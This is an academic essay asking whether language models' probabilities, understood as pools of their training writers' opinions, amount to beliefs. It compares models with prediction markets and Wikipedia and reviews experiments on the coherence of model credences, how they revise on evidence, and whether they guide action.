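One could ask instead what the writers would believe if they discussed the matter, since some accounts of group belief count hypothetical discussions. Simulating the discussion with language models is an unreliable way to find out. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave model agents initial beliefs and had them replay human discussions. The agents agreed too much. Telling them to stay in their roles reduced this considerably, and adding reminders of their initial beliefs at every turn did not reduce it further. Reasoning models mostly changed their answers towards the correct one, so the excess agreement was not just due to agents giving in to each other. The paper presents this as a limit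 of its method, not as a general finding about how models represent people.

Discussion can also lead a group far from the average of its members' opinions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction between language models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or overturn their individual preferences, and that these effects depend on group size in unexpected ways. If human discussion has similar effects, the average of the writers' opinions is a poor guide to what they would conclude together.

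*Believing is said of groups in many ways* argues that no single account of group belief is right for every purpose. A simple majority account is adequate for describing public opinion, and an average of credences would work equally well. Assigning responsibility requires more. If a company lies about its product, a fine can lead its shareholders to put pressure on the board, and a court can order the company to change how it forms its views. Neither remedy would make sense for the writers of a training text, who have no shared funds and no shared procedure for forming views.

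## What do prediction markets and encyclopedias show?

People who trade in a prediction market or edit Wikipedia have accepted a method for combining their contributions into a single price or article. Most traders still disagree with the price, and editors can settle on a sentence that some of them doubt. Some researchers think language models are the same kind of system, with output that can be useful without anybody believing it, though the people who wrote the training text never agreed on a method for combining their views.

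### What a price measures

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a contract on a candidate's victory costs 60 cents, people often say that the market gives the candidate a 60% chance. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Manski (2005) showed that such a price reveals less about the traders' credences than most people had assumed.

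In Manski's model, all traders want to maximize their expected winnings, and their budgets are unrelated to their credences. Anyone whose credence is above the price expects to profit from every contract they buy, so they spend their whole budget on these contracts. Anyone whose credence is below the price spends their whole budget on the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen.

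Suppose there are 100 traders with $1 each, and 60 of them have a credence above 0.6. At a price of 60 cents, they buy 60 / 0.6 = 100 contracts. The other 40 buy 40 / 0.4 = 100 opposite contracts. Each pair of contracts costs $1 and pays out $1, so the market balances. In general, the price B is the number for which

B = the share of traders whose credence is above B

Mukhtar Ali derived the same equation in 1977 for bets on two-horse races. If rich and poor traders have different beliefs, the equation holds for shares of the money instead of shares of the traders.

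A price of 0.6 therefore shows that 60% of the traders have a credence above 0.6, but not how far above. The average credence is lowest if those 60% are barely above 0.6 and the rest are at 0, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It is highest if the 60% are certain and the rest are barely below 0.6, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. For a price B, the limits are B² and 2B − B², so prices near 0 or 1 narrow the range much more than prices near 0.5. At a price of 0.95, for example, the average credence is above 0.90.

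Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post about an early draft, objects that nobody had claimed the price was the traders' average belief. Supporters of prediction markets claim that the price is a good predictor, perhaps the best, and Manski did not dispute this. The two claims are separate, so if prices predict well, a newspaper reader has a reason to adopt the price as a credence whether or not any trader holds it.

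### When the price is an average

Manski's traders are reckless, since someone with a credence of 0.61 stakes everything on a contract that costs 60 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, consider traders whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. For them, losing half their money is as bad as doubling it is good, so they stake a lot only when they see a large advantage. At a price of B, a trader with wealth y and credence q buys

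y(q − B) / (B(1 − B))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases must equal sales, so these numbers have to sum to zero over all traders. That happens only when B is the average credence weighted by wealth, which makes the price a linear pool.

Suppose three traders with $100 each have credences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in some event. The price is 0.6, and the first trader buys 125 contracts from the third. The second trader, the only one whose credence matches the price, doesn't trade.

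The same credences can produce very different numbers, depending on what people do with them. Take the earlier case of 60 people with a credence of 0.55 and 40 with a credence of 0.05, and suppose that all are equally rich:

| What they do | Result |
|---|---|
| Each writes down whether they expect the event | 60% of the texts predict it |
| They bet as in Manski's model | A price of 0.55 |
| They bet with logarithmic utility | A price of 0.35, the average credence |

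Real traders may have neither attitude to risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated several other attitudes and found that the price was usually within about a percentage point of the average credence when credences spanned 10 points. The gap was larger when traders disagreed more, and largest for prices near 0 or 1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's model the worst case. Manski acknowledges the result about logarithmic utility, but replies that a price generally depends on the traders' credences, budgets and attitudes to risk together.

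On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's victory cost 55 cents, while about 62% of people in polls thought Bush more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated which distributions of credence could produce both figures. The average credence was between 0.54 and 0.59 under every set of assumptions they tried. If the people polled resembled the traders, counting their best guesses made the public look more confident than it was. Counting best guesses in a training text can have the same effect.

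Wolfers and Zitzewitz also had direct reports of credences from a contest in which an average of 1,320 players per game estimated each American football team's chance of winning. The contest's quadratic scoring rewarded honest estimates. Market prices were close to the players' average but slightly further from 0.5, as expected from traders who are more cautious than logarithmic utility implies. This is fairly good evidence that prices approximate average opinion, but it is not conclusive. The contest's players may have differed from the market's traders, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz left out players who often answered 0 or 1.

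### How a market learns

Kelly betting is a rule that makes a gambler's wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Following it amounts to having logarithmic utility. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a series of markets in which everyone bets this way.

If the event happens, the wealth of a trader with credence pᵢ is multiplied by pᵢ/B. In the example with three traders, the first goes from $100 to $150 and the third falls to $50. If it doesn't happen, the first falls to $25 and the third rises to $175. A trader's share of the wealth is also their weight in the price, so the weights follow Raiffa's rule, as the weights on writers do in an ideal text predictor. If the event happened and each trader then had the same credence as before about another event, the price for that event would be 0.70.

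Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that such a market does nearly as well as its best trader. They measure accuracy by the logarithmic loss, summed over all the markets. If the market's loss is L, trader i's is Lᵢ, and the trader started with a share wᵢ of the wealth, then the trader's share at the end is

wᵢ exp(L − Lᵢ)

No share can exceed 1, so L is at most Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ). With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total loss is at most 4.6 higher than the best trader's, however many events they bet on. This holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

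In a simulation, 100 traders with fixed credences, spread at random between 0 and 1, bet repeatedly on an event with a true chance of 0.5. The price stayed very close to the event's observed frequency. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the share of wealth held at each credence matched the probability a Bayesian would give to that chance, having started by treating all chances as equally likely. That Bayesian would give the event a probability of 11/17, or about 0.65, in the next round. Beygelzimer and colleagues call this "a kind of collective Bayesianity", although no individual trader's credence changed.

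Traders who doubt their own judgement can bet only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to moving one's credence part of the way towards the price, so traders partly choose their own weights. Someone who trusted the price completely would bet nothing. In theory, rational traders who face other rational traders should all trust it completely, because the price already reflects what the others know. If everyone held the price as their own credence, there would be no trade.

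### Traders and writers

Owain Evans suggested that models often answer questions by something like a weighted vote, and loosely compared them to markets and to PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. The comparison with markets is exact in one respect, because the weights in an ideal base model follow the same formula and so the guarantee about the best trader also holds for the model. If a writer produced a share π of the documents, the model's total loss on one of those documents is at most ln(1/π) higher than the loss of a perfect model of that writer. For someone who wrote a millionth of the documents, the limit is 13.8 nats, or about 0.0014 nats per token in a document of 10,000 tokens.

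But the guarantee only covers predicting text, whether or not the text is true. A trader who is wrong loses money and influence, while a journalist who gets a date wrong may lose readers but keeps the same share of the training text.

Traders also choose whether to take part, so people who know nothing about an event can stay out of the market. Writers chose to publish, but most did not choose to have their words averaged with other people's. A writer who thinks a remark is a wild guess can give it less weight only by hedging it or leaving it out.

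Finally, traders can correct a price. If contracts on an event and on its opposite cost $1.10 together, anyone can sell both and keep 10 cents. Nobody earns money by removing such an inconsistency from a language model. This may be one reason the probabilities Li and colleagues obtained for statements and their negations often did not sum to 1.

### How Wikipedia reaches its text

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, within three main rules. Editors must have a reliable published source for any claim that readers might challenge. They may not add their own research. They should write from a neutral point of view, describing the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence. Editors who disagree argue on the article's talk page, where they are supposed to seek a consensus based on sources and rules instead of counting votes. If they can't reach one, they can ask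 other editors to comment.

When sources conflict, editors usually say who holds which view. Suppose nine historians write that 5,000 soldiers died in a battle and a tenth writes that 8,000 did. A base model that matched their books would answer 8,000 about one time in ten. A Wikipedia article would more likely say that most historians estimate 5,000 deaths and name the one who estimates 8,000. All ten could accept this sentence, because it is about what historians think. Attribution therefore lets editors describe a dispute without averaging the estimates.

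The rule about proportion resembles a linear pool, with reliable sources as the members and space in the article in place of probability. But the weights differ greatly from those in a training text. Wikipedia's article on the Earth, an example given in the policy, does not mention that some people still think the Earth is flat, whereas a base model has to predict those people's sentences too.

A training text keeps both sides of a contradiction, which makes it more like Andreas's invented encyclopedia, whose authors never edited each other's articles, than like Wikipedia. If a Wikipedia editor changes "Canberra" to "Sydney", somebody will probably soon change it back. But Wikipedia isn't fully consistent, since two articles can give different death tolls for the same battle until somebody notices.

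### Does Wikipedia believe or testify?

Wikipedia editors can agree on a sentence without agreeing that it is true. In 2012, the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct Wikipedia's account of what had inspired *The Human Stain*. An administrator replied that Wikipedia needed secondary sources, even for an author's statements about his own book. Roth then published an open letter on the *New Yorker*'s website, which editors could cite, and they changed the article. An editor could have rejected the original correction without thinking Roth was wrong. On Gilbert's account, editors who settle a sentence together may well be jointly committed to a claim, but that claim seems closer to "the sources support this" than to "this is true".

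Philosophers have mostly asked whether Wikipedia testifies, roughly in the sense that a witness or a teacher tells people things. In *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* (2009), Tollefsen considers whether an article's testimony comes from its individual editors or from Wikipedia itself. Tollefsen regards group testimony as a paradigm of collective epistemic agency, roughly a group's capacity to know things and inform others as a group. Tollefsen had argued in *Group testimony* (2007) that readers who rely on a group do not have to monitor each member's trustworthiness, because there are ways to monitor the group's.

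Goodwin argues in *The Authority of Wikipedia* that if we should rely on people only because of what they know, we should never believe Wikipedia, since we can't tell what its anonymous contributors know. Goodwin suggests that the contributors' evident passion for the project gives readers a different reason to trust it. According to The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's own newspaper, Don Fallis argued that Wikipedia's epistemic consequences are good on the whole.

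None of these reasons for trust obviously requires Wikipedia to believe anything. In *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, Faulkner (2018) divides explanations of how people learn from a group's testimony into those that require the group itself to have knowledge and those that don't. The second kind seems sufficient for Wikipedia, because a reader can learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia from an article whose editors checked their sources. Even a single speaker can pass on knowledge without believing it. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds still teaches it accurately, and the pupils learn about it.

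Tollefsen's point about monitoring applies well to language models, because a user can check how often a model's answers are right without knowing anything about the people who wrote its training text. Goodwin's reason for trust does not apply, because most of those people had never heard of the project and so had no passion for it.

### Models as cultural and social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) group language models with markets and Wikipedia. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and libraries, let people use information that others have gathered. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, condense what many people know or want into a simple form that helps them coordinate. For instance, a wheat buyer can act on the price without knowing anything about farming.

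Farrell and colleagues argue that large models do both. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters were in the training text, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They suggest that people see an agent there because characters are easier to think about than large systems. People also talk about markets and states as if they were agents.

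Shalizi (2025) argues in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and lack even the kind of goal that a thermostat has. They handle new prompts by treating them like similar old ones, which Shalizi compares to a statistical technique called partial pooling. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi add that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions either, though people have often treated them as if they did. If this is right, a model's probability of 0.6 is like a prediction market price of 60 cents, which summarises many people's contributions but is nobody's belief.

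The comparison with libraries fits the training text best. A library can hold one book that names Canberra and another that names Sydney without having a view. But readers use a catalogue to find particular books and then decide which to trust, while a model weights the writers itself and usually doesn't identify them. Shalizi notes that people with the right access can trace how much each document influenced an answer, but ordinary users don't have that access.

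Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, criticise earlier statements of the view by Gopnik and others. But they first defend it against the objection that libraries and photocopiers, unlike models, never produce new sentences. A photocopied page refers to Shakespeare because the original's author did. A model's new sentences can inherit their meaning similarly, because the model takes its words from meaningful text and reliably preserves that text's intelligibility. A model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

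New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so the reference can't come from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether it could come from the intentions of the raters, the developers, the user or the reader, and find problems with each. For example, the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random generator had produced the prompt.

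A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, and on that view such cases are evidence that models have both. Lederman and Mahowald admit that more work is needed to show how reliably models can do this. The case is also compatible with the averaging claim, since writers who invent a pseudonym tend to keep using it, and a pool of such writers would too. But it weakens the claim that all the meaning in a model's output comes from its writers.

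Another difficulty is that some social technologies may be agents. Farrell and colleagues count bureaucracies as social technologies, and List and Pettit would count a suitably organised bureaucracy as an agent with beliefs. A market differs from such a bureaucracy because traders have no procedure for acting together on the price. James Evans, one of Farrell's co-authors, has since written about collective agency with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They cite the 2025 paper with approval, but also say that corporations and states act with an agency that no individual member can fully control.

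Evans and colleagues describe reasoning models as containing "societies of thought", in which different perspectives question each other, check claims and reconcile them in the model's written reasoning. These exchanges become more common when developers reward a model only for correct answers, and they account for part of its accuracy on hard problems. Such a model has something like a talk page, where it can resolve contradictions left over from its training text. They also describe models running as agents that split a task among copies of themselves and combine the results. Prices and card catalogues can't act on the information they contain, so they are weaker analogies for these agents than for a base model.

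## Can something whose probabilities are a pool be a believer?

A weighted average of other people's opinions can be somebody's own credence, so a model could have beliefs even if its probabilities are a pool. Whether it has them depends on how it uses those probabilities. Strong post-trained models use their probabilities much as a believer would, though with measurable failures. A base model's probabilities look more like credences about text than about the world.

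### Two arguments against belief

In Andreas's invented encyclopedia, different authors believe incompatible things, so a model trained on it may assert in one article what it denies in the next. Andreas concludes that the model as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because it has no stable view of its toy world. It starts each text without commitments and acquires them as it writes. If it happens to produce "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", it has to continue as someone who believes they are sentient, but in another sample it may write as a sceptical botanist.

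Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a reason for doubt that applies even when writers agree. Given the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model predicts which words tend to follow in human text. It does the same with "Twinkle twinkle" and with a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, although the first continuation is true of the world, the second is a line from a rhyme and the third is true only in a novel. Shanahan therefore thinks that knowing "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A bare model may contain knowledge, but so does an encyclopedia, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia literally believes anything. On Shanahan's view, a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in response to evidence from the world.

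*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues similarly that training only corrects predictions of tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model has must be about correlations between tokens. That inference is too quick, because a system can represent things other than what its training rewards. Evolution selected for reproduction, but most human beliefs are about other things.

The theory of pooling can help assess Andreas's argument but not Shanahan's, because only Andreas's depends on disagreement among authors. Shanahan's would apply equally to a model trained on the works of one perfectly consistent author.

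### A weighted average as one person's credence

Contradictory samples from a model are weak evidence that it lacks a credence. Suppose Raquel has a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and every day she writes a sentence naming the capital, choosing Canberra with probability 0.6 and Sydney otherwise. Her opinion isn't firm, and about half the time she will contradict what she wrote the day before, but she has the same credence throughout.

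Raquel could also have reached 0.6 by pooling. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, imagines that she has a credence of r in some claim S and learns that her peer Quassim has a credence of q. She moves to wq + (1 − w)r, where w is the weight she gives him. Genest and Schervish showed in 1985 that this can be an ordinary Bayesian update, with Quassim's opinion as the evidence. Let g(q) be how probable Raquel thought it was that Quassim would have the credence q, and f(q | S) how probable she would have thought it if she had known that S was true. Her update gives the linear pool exactly when

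f(q | S) / g(q) = 1 − w + wq/r

Suppose r is 0.4, q is 0.8 and w is 0.5. The right-hand side is 1.5, so Quassim's opinion is 1.5 times as probable if S is true as it is overall. Multiplying Raquel's 0.4 by 1.5 gives 0.6, which is also the average of 0.4 and 0.8. For the two methods to agree at every value of q, Raquel must have expected Quassim's credence to equal her own on average. If she had expected it to be higher, and trusted him at all, she should already have raised hers.

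Romeijn also interprets the weight. Under certain assumptions, it equals Quassim's probability of endorsing S if it is true minus his probability of endorsing it if it is false. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, his weight is 0.5. If he is equally likely to endorse S either way, his weight is 0. Raquel's weights therefore measure how well people's opinions track the truth, whereas a base model's weights measure how likely each person is to have written the text so far.

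Linear pooling is not always a sensible way to defer to others. Romeijn describes a result by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) about a decision maker who starts with the same prior as some experts, gathers no evidence of her own and defers to those who do. If she pools linearly, the weight on her own opinion cannot be positive. Baccelli and Stewart (2020) argue that linear pooling is inconsistent with this sort of deference, and prove that under further assumptions only the geometric pool is coherent. Romeijn replies that the assumptions may be too strict, especially for peers who do not simply defer. Either way, these results concern when a rational person should pool linearly. Someone who pools linearly when they shouldn't still ends up with a credence, just as someone unsure of a coin's bias has a credence that is a mixture.

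If Raquel writes her credence of 0.6 on a slip of paper, the number on the slip has the same value and history as her credence. But Raquel will bet according to her credence and change it if she finds an atlas, while the slip does nothing with the number. So the form of a pool does not distinguish a believer from a record of beliefs, and Andreas's argument is incomplete without an account of what the model does with its probabilities.

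### From token probabilities to credences

Anyone who wants to examine how a model uses its credences first needs a way to measure them. Hofweber and colleagues propose one in *Are language models rational?* They consider the prompt "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, such as "yes" and "sure", and of every way of dissenting. If the totals are as(p) and ds(p), the model's credence in p is

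cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model assents with a probability of 0.48, dissents with 0.32 and otherwise avoids the question. Its credence is then 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.6. Hofweber and colleagues say this method measures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

The formula yields a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues think that only some models have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, while someone who only imagines it is not. A base model's internal states serve to predict text. Even a detailed map of the world inside the network would be defective only if it led to bad predictions, and a false map that predicted the text better would be an improvement. Hofweber and colleagues conclude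 that base models generally have no beliefs. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can give a model's states the new function of representing the world accurately. Adding a camera can do the same, as can training on text that developers selected because it was true.

Hofweber and colleagues say that it is not enough for the selected text to be true by accident. Two developers might train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, one because it is reliable and the other because it is cheap. Under this condition, oddly, only the first network would have beliefs, although both would behave identically in every experiment. They also acknowledge a problem with human feedback, which strictly speaking rewards what the raters believe to be true rather than what is true.

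Keeling and Street are more cautious. They interpret scientists' attributions of credences to models literally, partly because many of these scientists want models to be honest about their own confidence. The scientists distinguish this honesty from good calibration, which a model could achieve by imitating a well-calibrated person.

Keeling and Street find the evidence that models have credences inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model finds its way around a simulated environment using only text, but so might learned patterns in language. Researchers can also train a classifier to tell from a network's internal state, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But Keeling and Street point out that the classifier would work even if the state were a desire, as long as the strength of the model's desires happened to correlate with the truth.

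Keeling and Street also doubt the methods for measuring a model's credences. When a model states its confidence, the number is one random draw from several it might have given. Asking many times shows how often it gives each answer, but these frequencies depend on the temperature and on whether the program draws from all tokens or only the most probable ones. Even if researchers draw from the full distribution at the training temperature, Keeling and Street see no explanation of why the frequencies should match the model's credences.

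Another problem is that a credence is in a proposition, which people can express in many ways, while token probabilities depend on the wording. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities for "yes". Keeling and Street also reject formulas like the one above because such formulas ignore answers like "probably" and "unlikely". Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedges deliberately, so they can ask separately whether a model's hedges match its credence. But suppose a model says "probably" with a probability of 0.89, "yes" with 0.10 and "no" with 0.01. The formula gives a credence of 0.91, which is higher than most people would mean by "probably". Keeling and Street seem right that ignoring hedges discards relevant information.

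We can partly answer these doubts by checking whether a number behaves like a credence. A person's credences fit together reasonably well, change in response to evidence and guide what the person does. Each feature is a test of whether a probability is the model's own. The 50% that summarised the three epidemiologists' opinions on polio would pass only the first test, since a published average doesn't respond to new evidence or act.

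### Coherence

Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.6 both to a claim and to its negation. Its total penalty on the quadratic score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever is true, whereas credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues infer that a model that aims at the truth ought to be coherent. They think a base model need not be, because it aims to match text that contradicts itself.

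In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the coherence of Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning. They used four medical tasks, two about heart disease and diabetes and two about feverish or crying children. Each model gave the probability that a patient had a condition, the probability of each possible value of some further fact about the patient, and the probability of the condition given each value. The first probability can be calculated from the others, but the gap between the direct and calculated answers was usually much larger for the language models than for a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently the best. Potash tested a similar rule on newer models and found average gaps of less than 2 percentage points for the strongest two, so this weakness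 may be disappearing.

However, coherence is a poor test of belief. People often have incoherent beliefs, and an average of coherent people's credences is coherent even if nobody holds it. Hofweber and colleagues add that when a post-trained model contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it is being irrational or reproducing contradictions in its training text. In related experiments, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of contradiction. Its probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was, as one would expect of a pool.

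### Revision on evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, various kinds of evidence before asking them questions. These are the results for GPT-4o on 200 science questions:

| What the model read first | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.925 | 73% |
| A passage supporting the right answer | 0.986 | 91.5% |
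| About half of that passage | 0.948 | 82% |
| The passage plus sentences contradicting it | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| The right answer, reached by guesswork or vague memory | 0.902 | 88% |
| A passage contradicting the original one | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| A passage belonging to another question | 0.861 | 70% |

Good evidence raised the model's confidence and misleading evidence lowered it. But an irrelevant passage, which should have made no difference, lowered confidence slightly more than the misleading evidence did. In a separate test, both models' stated confidence was higher after evidence that was more reputable, detailed, recent or experimental.

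On school mathematics problems, misleading reasoning raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. These figures measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave, so they don't show that it failed to respond to evidence. A reader who found the misleading reasoning convincing would also be confident in a new, wrong answer. Testing revision properly would require tracking the model's credence in a single claim. Both models are also weak by current standards.

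An ideal base model revises its probabilities after every token, but it uses each token as evidence about who is writing. It can therefore respond perfectly to evidence about its text and still respond badly to evidence about the world.

Hofweber and colleagues doubt that current language models have evidence, since the models perceive nothing, and they regard retraining as something that happens to a model instead of a rational response by it. This seems too strict for a model that can search for a document and change its answer after reading it. Shanahan's central example of belief is a person who is unsure whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and reports back. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says that "belief" becomes more appropriate as a system gains the ability to take in images, retrieve web pages, run programs or control a robot. Agents that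 do the first three are now common. Unlike a person, though, a model usually loses what it learns in a conversation unless another part of the system stores it, because the conversation doesn't change its network.

### Guidance of action

Yamin and colleagues also compared the models' stated probabilities with their decisions. In one conversation, a model read a patient's details and gave the probability of the condition. In another, it read the same details and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers used 200 cases for each task, with five repetitions.

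If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, two things should be true. First, as the probability rises, the decisions should move towards those that are better if the patient is ill. Second, among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should provide no further information about who is ill. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition but diagnoses it mainly in those who have it, the model must be using information that the 30% leaves out. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model meets both conditions, its behaviour is consistent with that of a roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities, without assuming anything specific about what the agent wants.

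Decisions clearly moved in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and the data were compatible with a weaker version of this pattern in 6 more. Only Llama's decisions about fever went against it. The second condition failed in all 16 combinations, though often narrowly. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5% for both DeepSeek and GPT-5 with high reasoning.

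A pool of writers could easily fail the second condition. Suppose a base model has learned from two equally common kinds of doctor, one that can read an electrocardiogram and one that can't and always puts the probability of heart disease at 50%. If the number comes from the second kind and the decision, in another conversation, comes from the first, the decision will contain information about the patient that the number doesn't. The strongest models failed only slightly, which suggests that their numbers and decisions share a source to a greater extent than in this example. The same models were also fairly insensitive to wording, which bears on one of Keeling and Street's doubts. When the prompt said that squared error would determine the score, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did between repetitions of the same prompt, while Llama's changed much more.

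Yamin and colleagues stress that passing their tests would not prove that a model believes what it says, since a sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass. The tests also don't show that confidence causes decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it does in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four post-trained models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They recorded the probability of each chosen answer, adjusted for calibration, and separately asked the model to rate its confidence. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and this effect was about ten times as large as those of alternative explanations, such as the kind of question.

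Kumaran and colleagues tested for causation by changing the internal state of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its average state on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, then added or subtracted this difference while the model responded to 500 other questions. The model abstained less when they added the difference and more when they subtracted it.

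This is good evidence that something in the network controls abstention, but it is less clear that the something is confidence in the answers. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added may partly represent a readiness to abstain. They also found that the main mechanism is a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, which is close to the behaviour they wanted to explain.

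The first two rounds avoid this difficulty, because the models had no option to abstain when the researchers measured their confidence. A model's own confidence rating also helped predict when it would abstain, even after accounting for its token probabilities, though the rating was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues found that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state. This supports Keeling and Street's suspicion that no current method measures a model's credence exactly, but it also makes it more likely that there is a credence to measure.

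### A pool that trains on its own text

Betz and Richardson's 2023 paper *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* is relevant to how a pool might come to meet these tests. They trained 60 small models on texts in an artificial language that could only be used to describe how 200 objects were ordered. Each model learned from 15 simulated authors, who were individually consistent but disagreed to varying degrees. They then hid the relation in a sentence about two objects and treated the model's probability for each possible relation as its credence.

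The trained models broke several rules of probability. Some also violated more than 15% of the transitivity constraints, which require that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. Betz and Richardson suggest that the models combine the authors' judgements sentence by sentence, much as a court can contradict itself by voting on each question separately.

But some of the transitivity violations may just reflect disagreement. Suppose three authors put the objects in the orders abc, bca and cab. Two of them put a before b, two put b before c, and only one puts a before c, so an equally weighted pool gives these claims probabilities of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. Betz and Richardson count a violation when the third number is lower than the product of the first two, which here is 0.44. Yet this pool follows the rules of probability, and Betz and Richardson acknowledge that their transitivity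 constraint is not one of them.

The models then trained on their own text. At each of 300 steps, a model started from claims it gave a high probability, wrote continuations, and trained on the sentences from its highest-scoring texts, along with some of the original sentences. This greatly reduced violations of transitivity and of most of the probability rules the models had broken. Next, the researchers introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own text came to accept the new sentence and adjusted their other credences roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. When models trained on the new sentence and their earlier beliefs without self-training, transitivity violations more than quadrupled.

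Self-training makes a pool more like a believer. The model's probabilities come to depend on each other as well as on how many authors made each claim, and learning a new fact changes what else the model accepts. But the procedure reinforces claims to which the model already gives high probability, so the added coherence may come partly from majority views replacing minority ones. The researchers also designed the training loop and decided which sentences to keep. The models improved on coherence and revision, but they used their credences only to complete text, so the experiment did not test whether they would act on them.

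Betz and Richardson compare self-training to reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this idea for large language models and reports that seeking coherence makes them more accurate. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but selects them for reward instead of coherence.

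### Base models and post-trained models

The case that base models have beliefs is weak. An ideal base model treats a prompt as evidence about who wrote it, and does nothing with its probabilities until somebody builds a system around it. If it has a credence of 0.6 in anything, that credence is most naturally in the proposition that the next word will be "Canberra". Andreas allows that in some contexts a model has beliefs in the thin sense that a robot's planning software does, but these are the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating. The evidence about base models is mostly theoretical, because Yamin, Kim, Kumaran and their colleagues tested only post-trained models.

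Shanahan thought in 2022 that post-training changed little. Before it, a model might describe an invented, divisive politician by completing "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult. Afterwards, it might write "a well-known politician", because it now predicts likely words that raters would approve of. This description may be correct, but the model could still have beliefs, since one way to produce approved answers is to keep track of what is true and act on it. Shanahan's 2024 note rejects the reading on which models cannot have beliefs because they are "just" predictors.

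The experiments suggest that strong post-trained models track the truth to some extent. Their probabilities respond to evidence, though not always correctly, and predict their decisions in separate conversations. It therefore seems reasonable to attribute credences to them, at least in the behaviourist sense of patterns in what they do. The numbers they state only approximate these credences, since their decisions use information that the numbers don't reflect.
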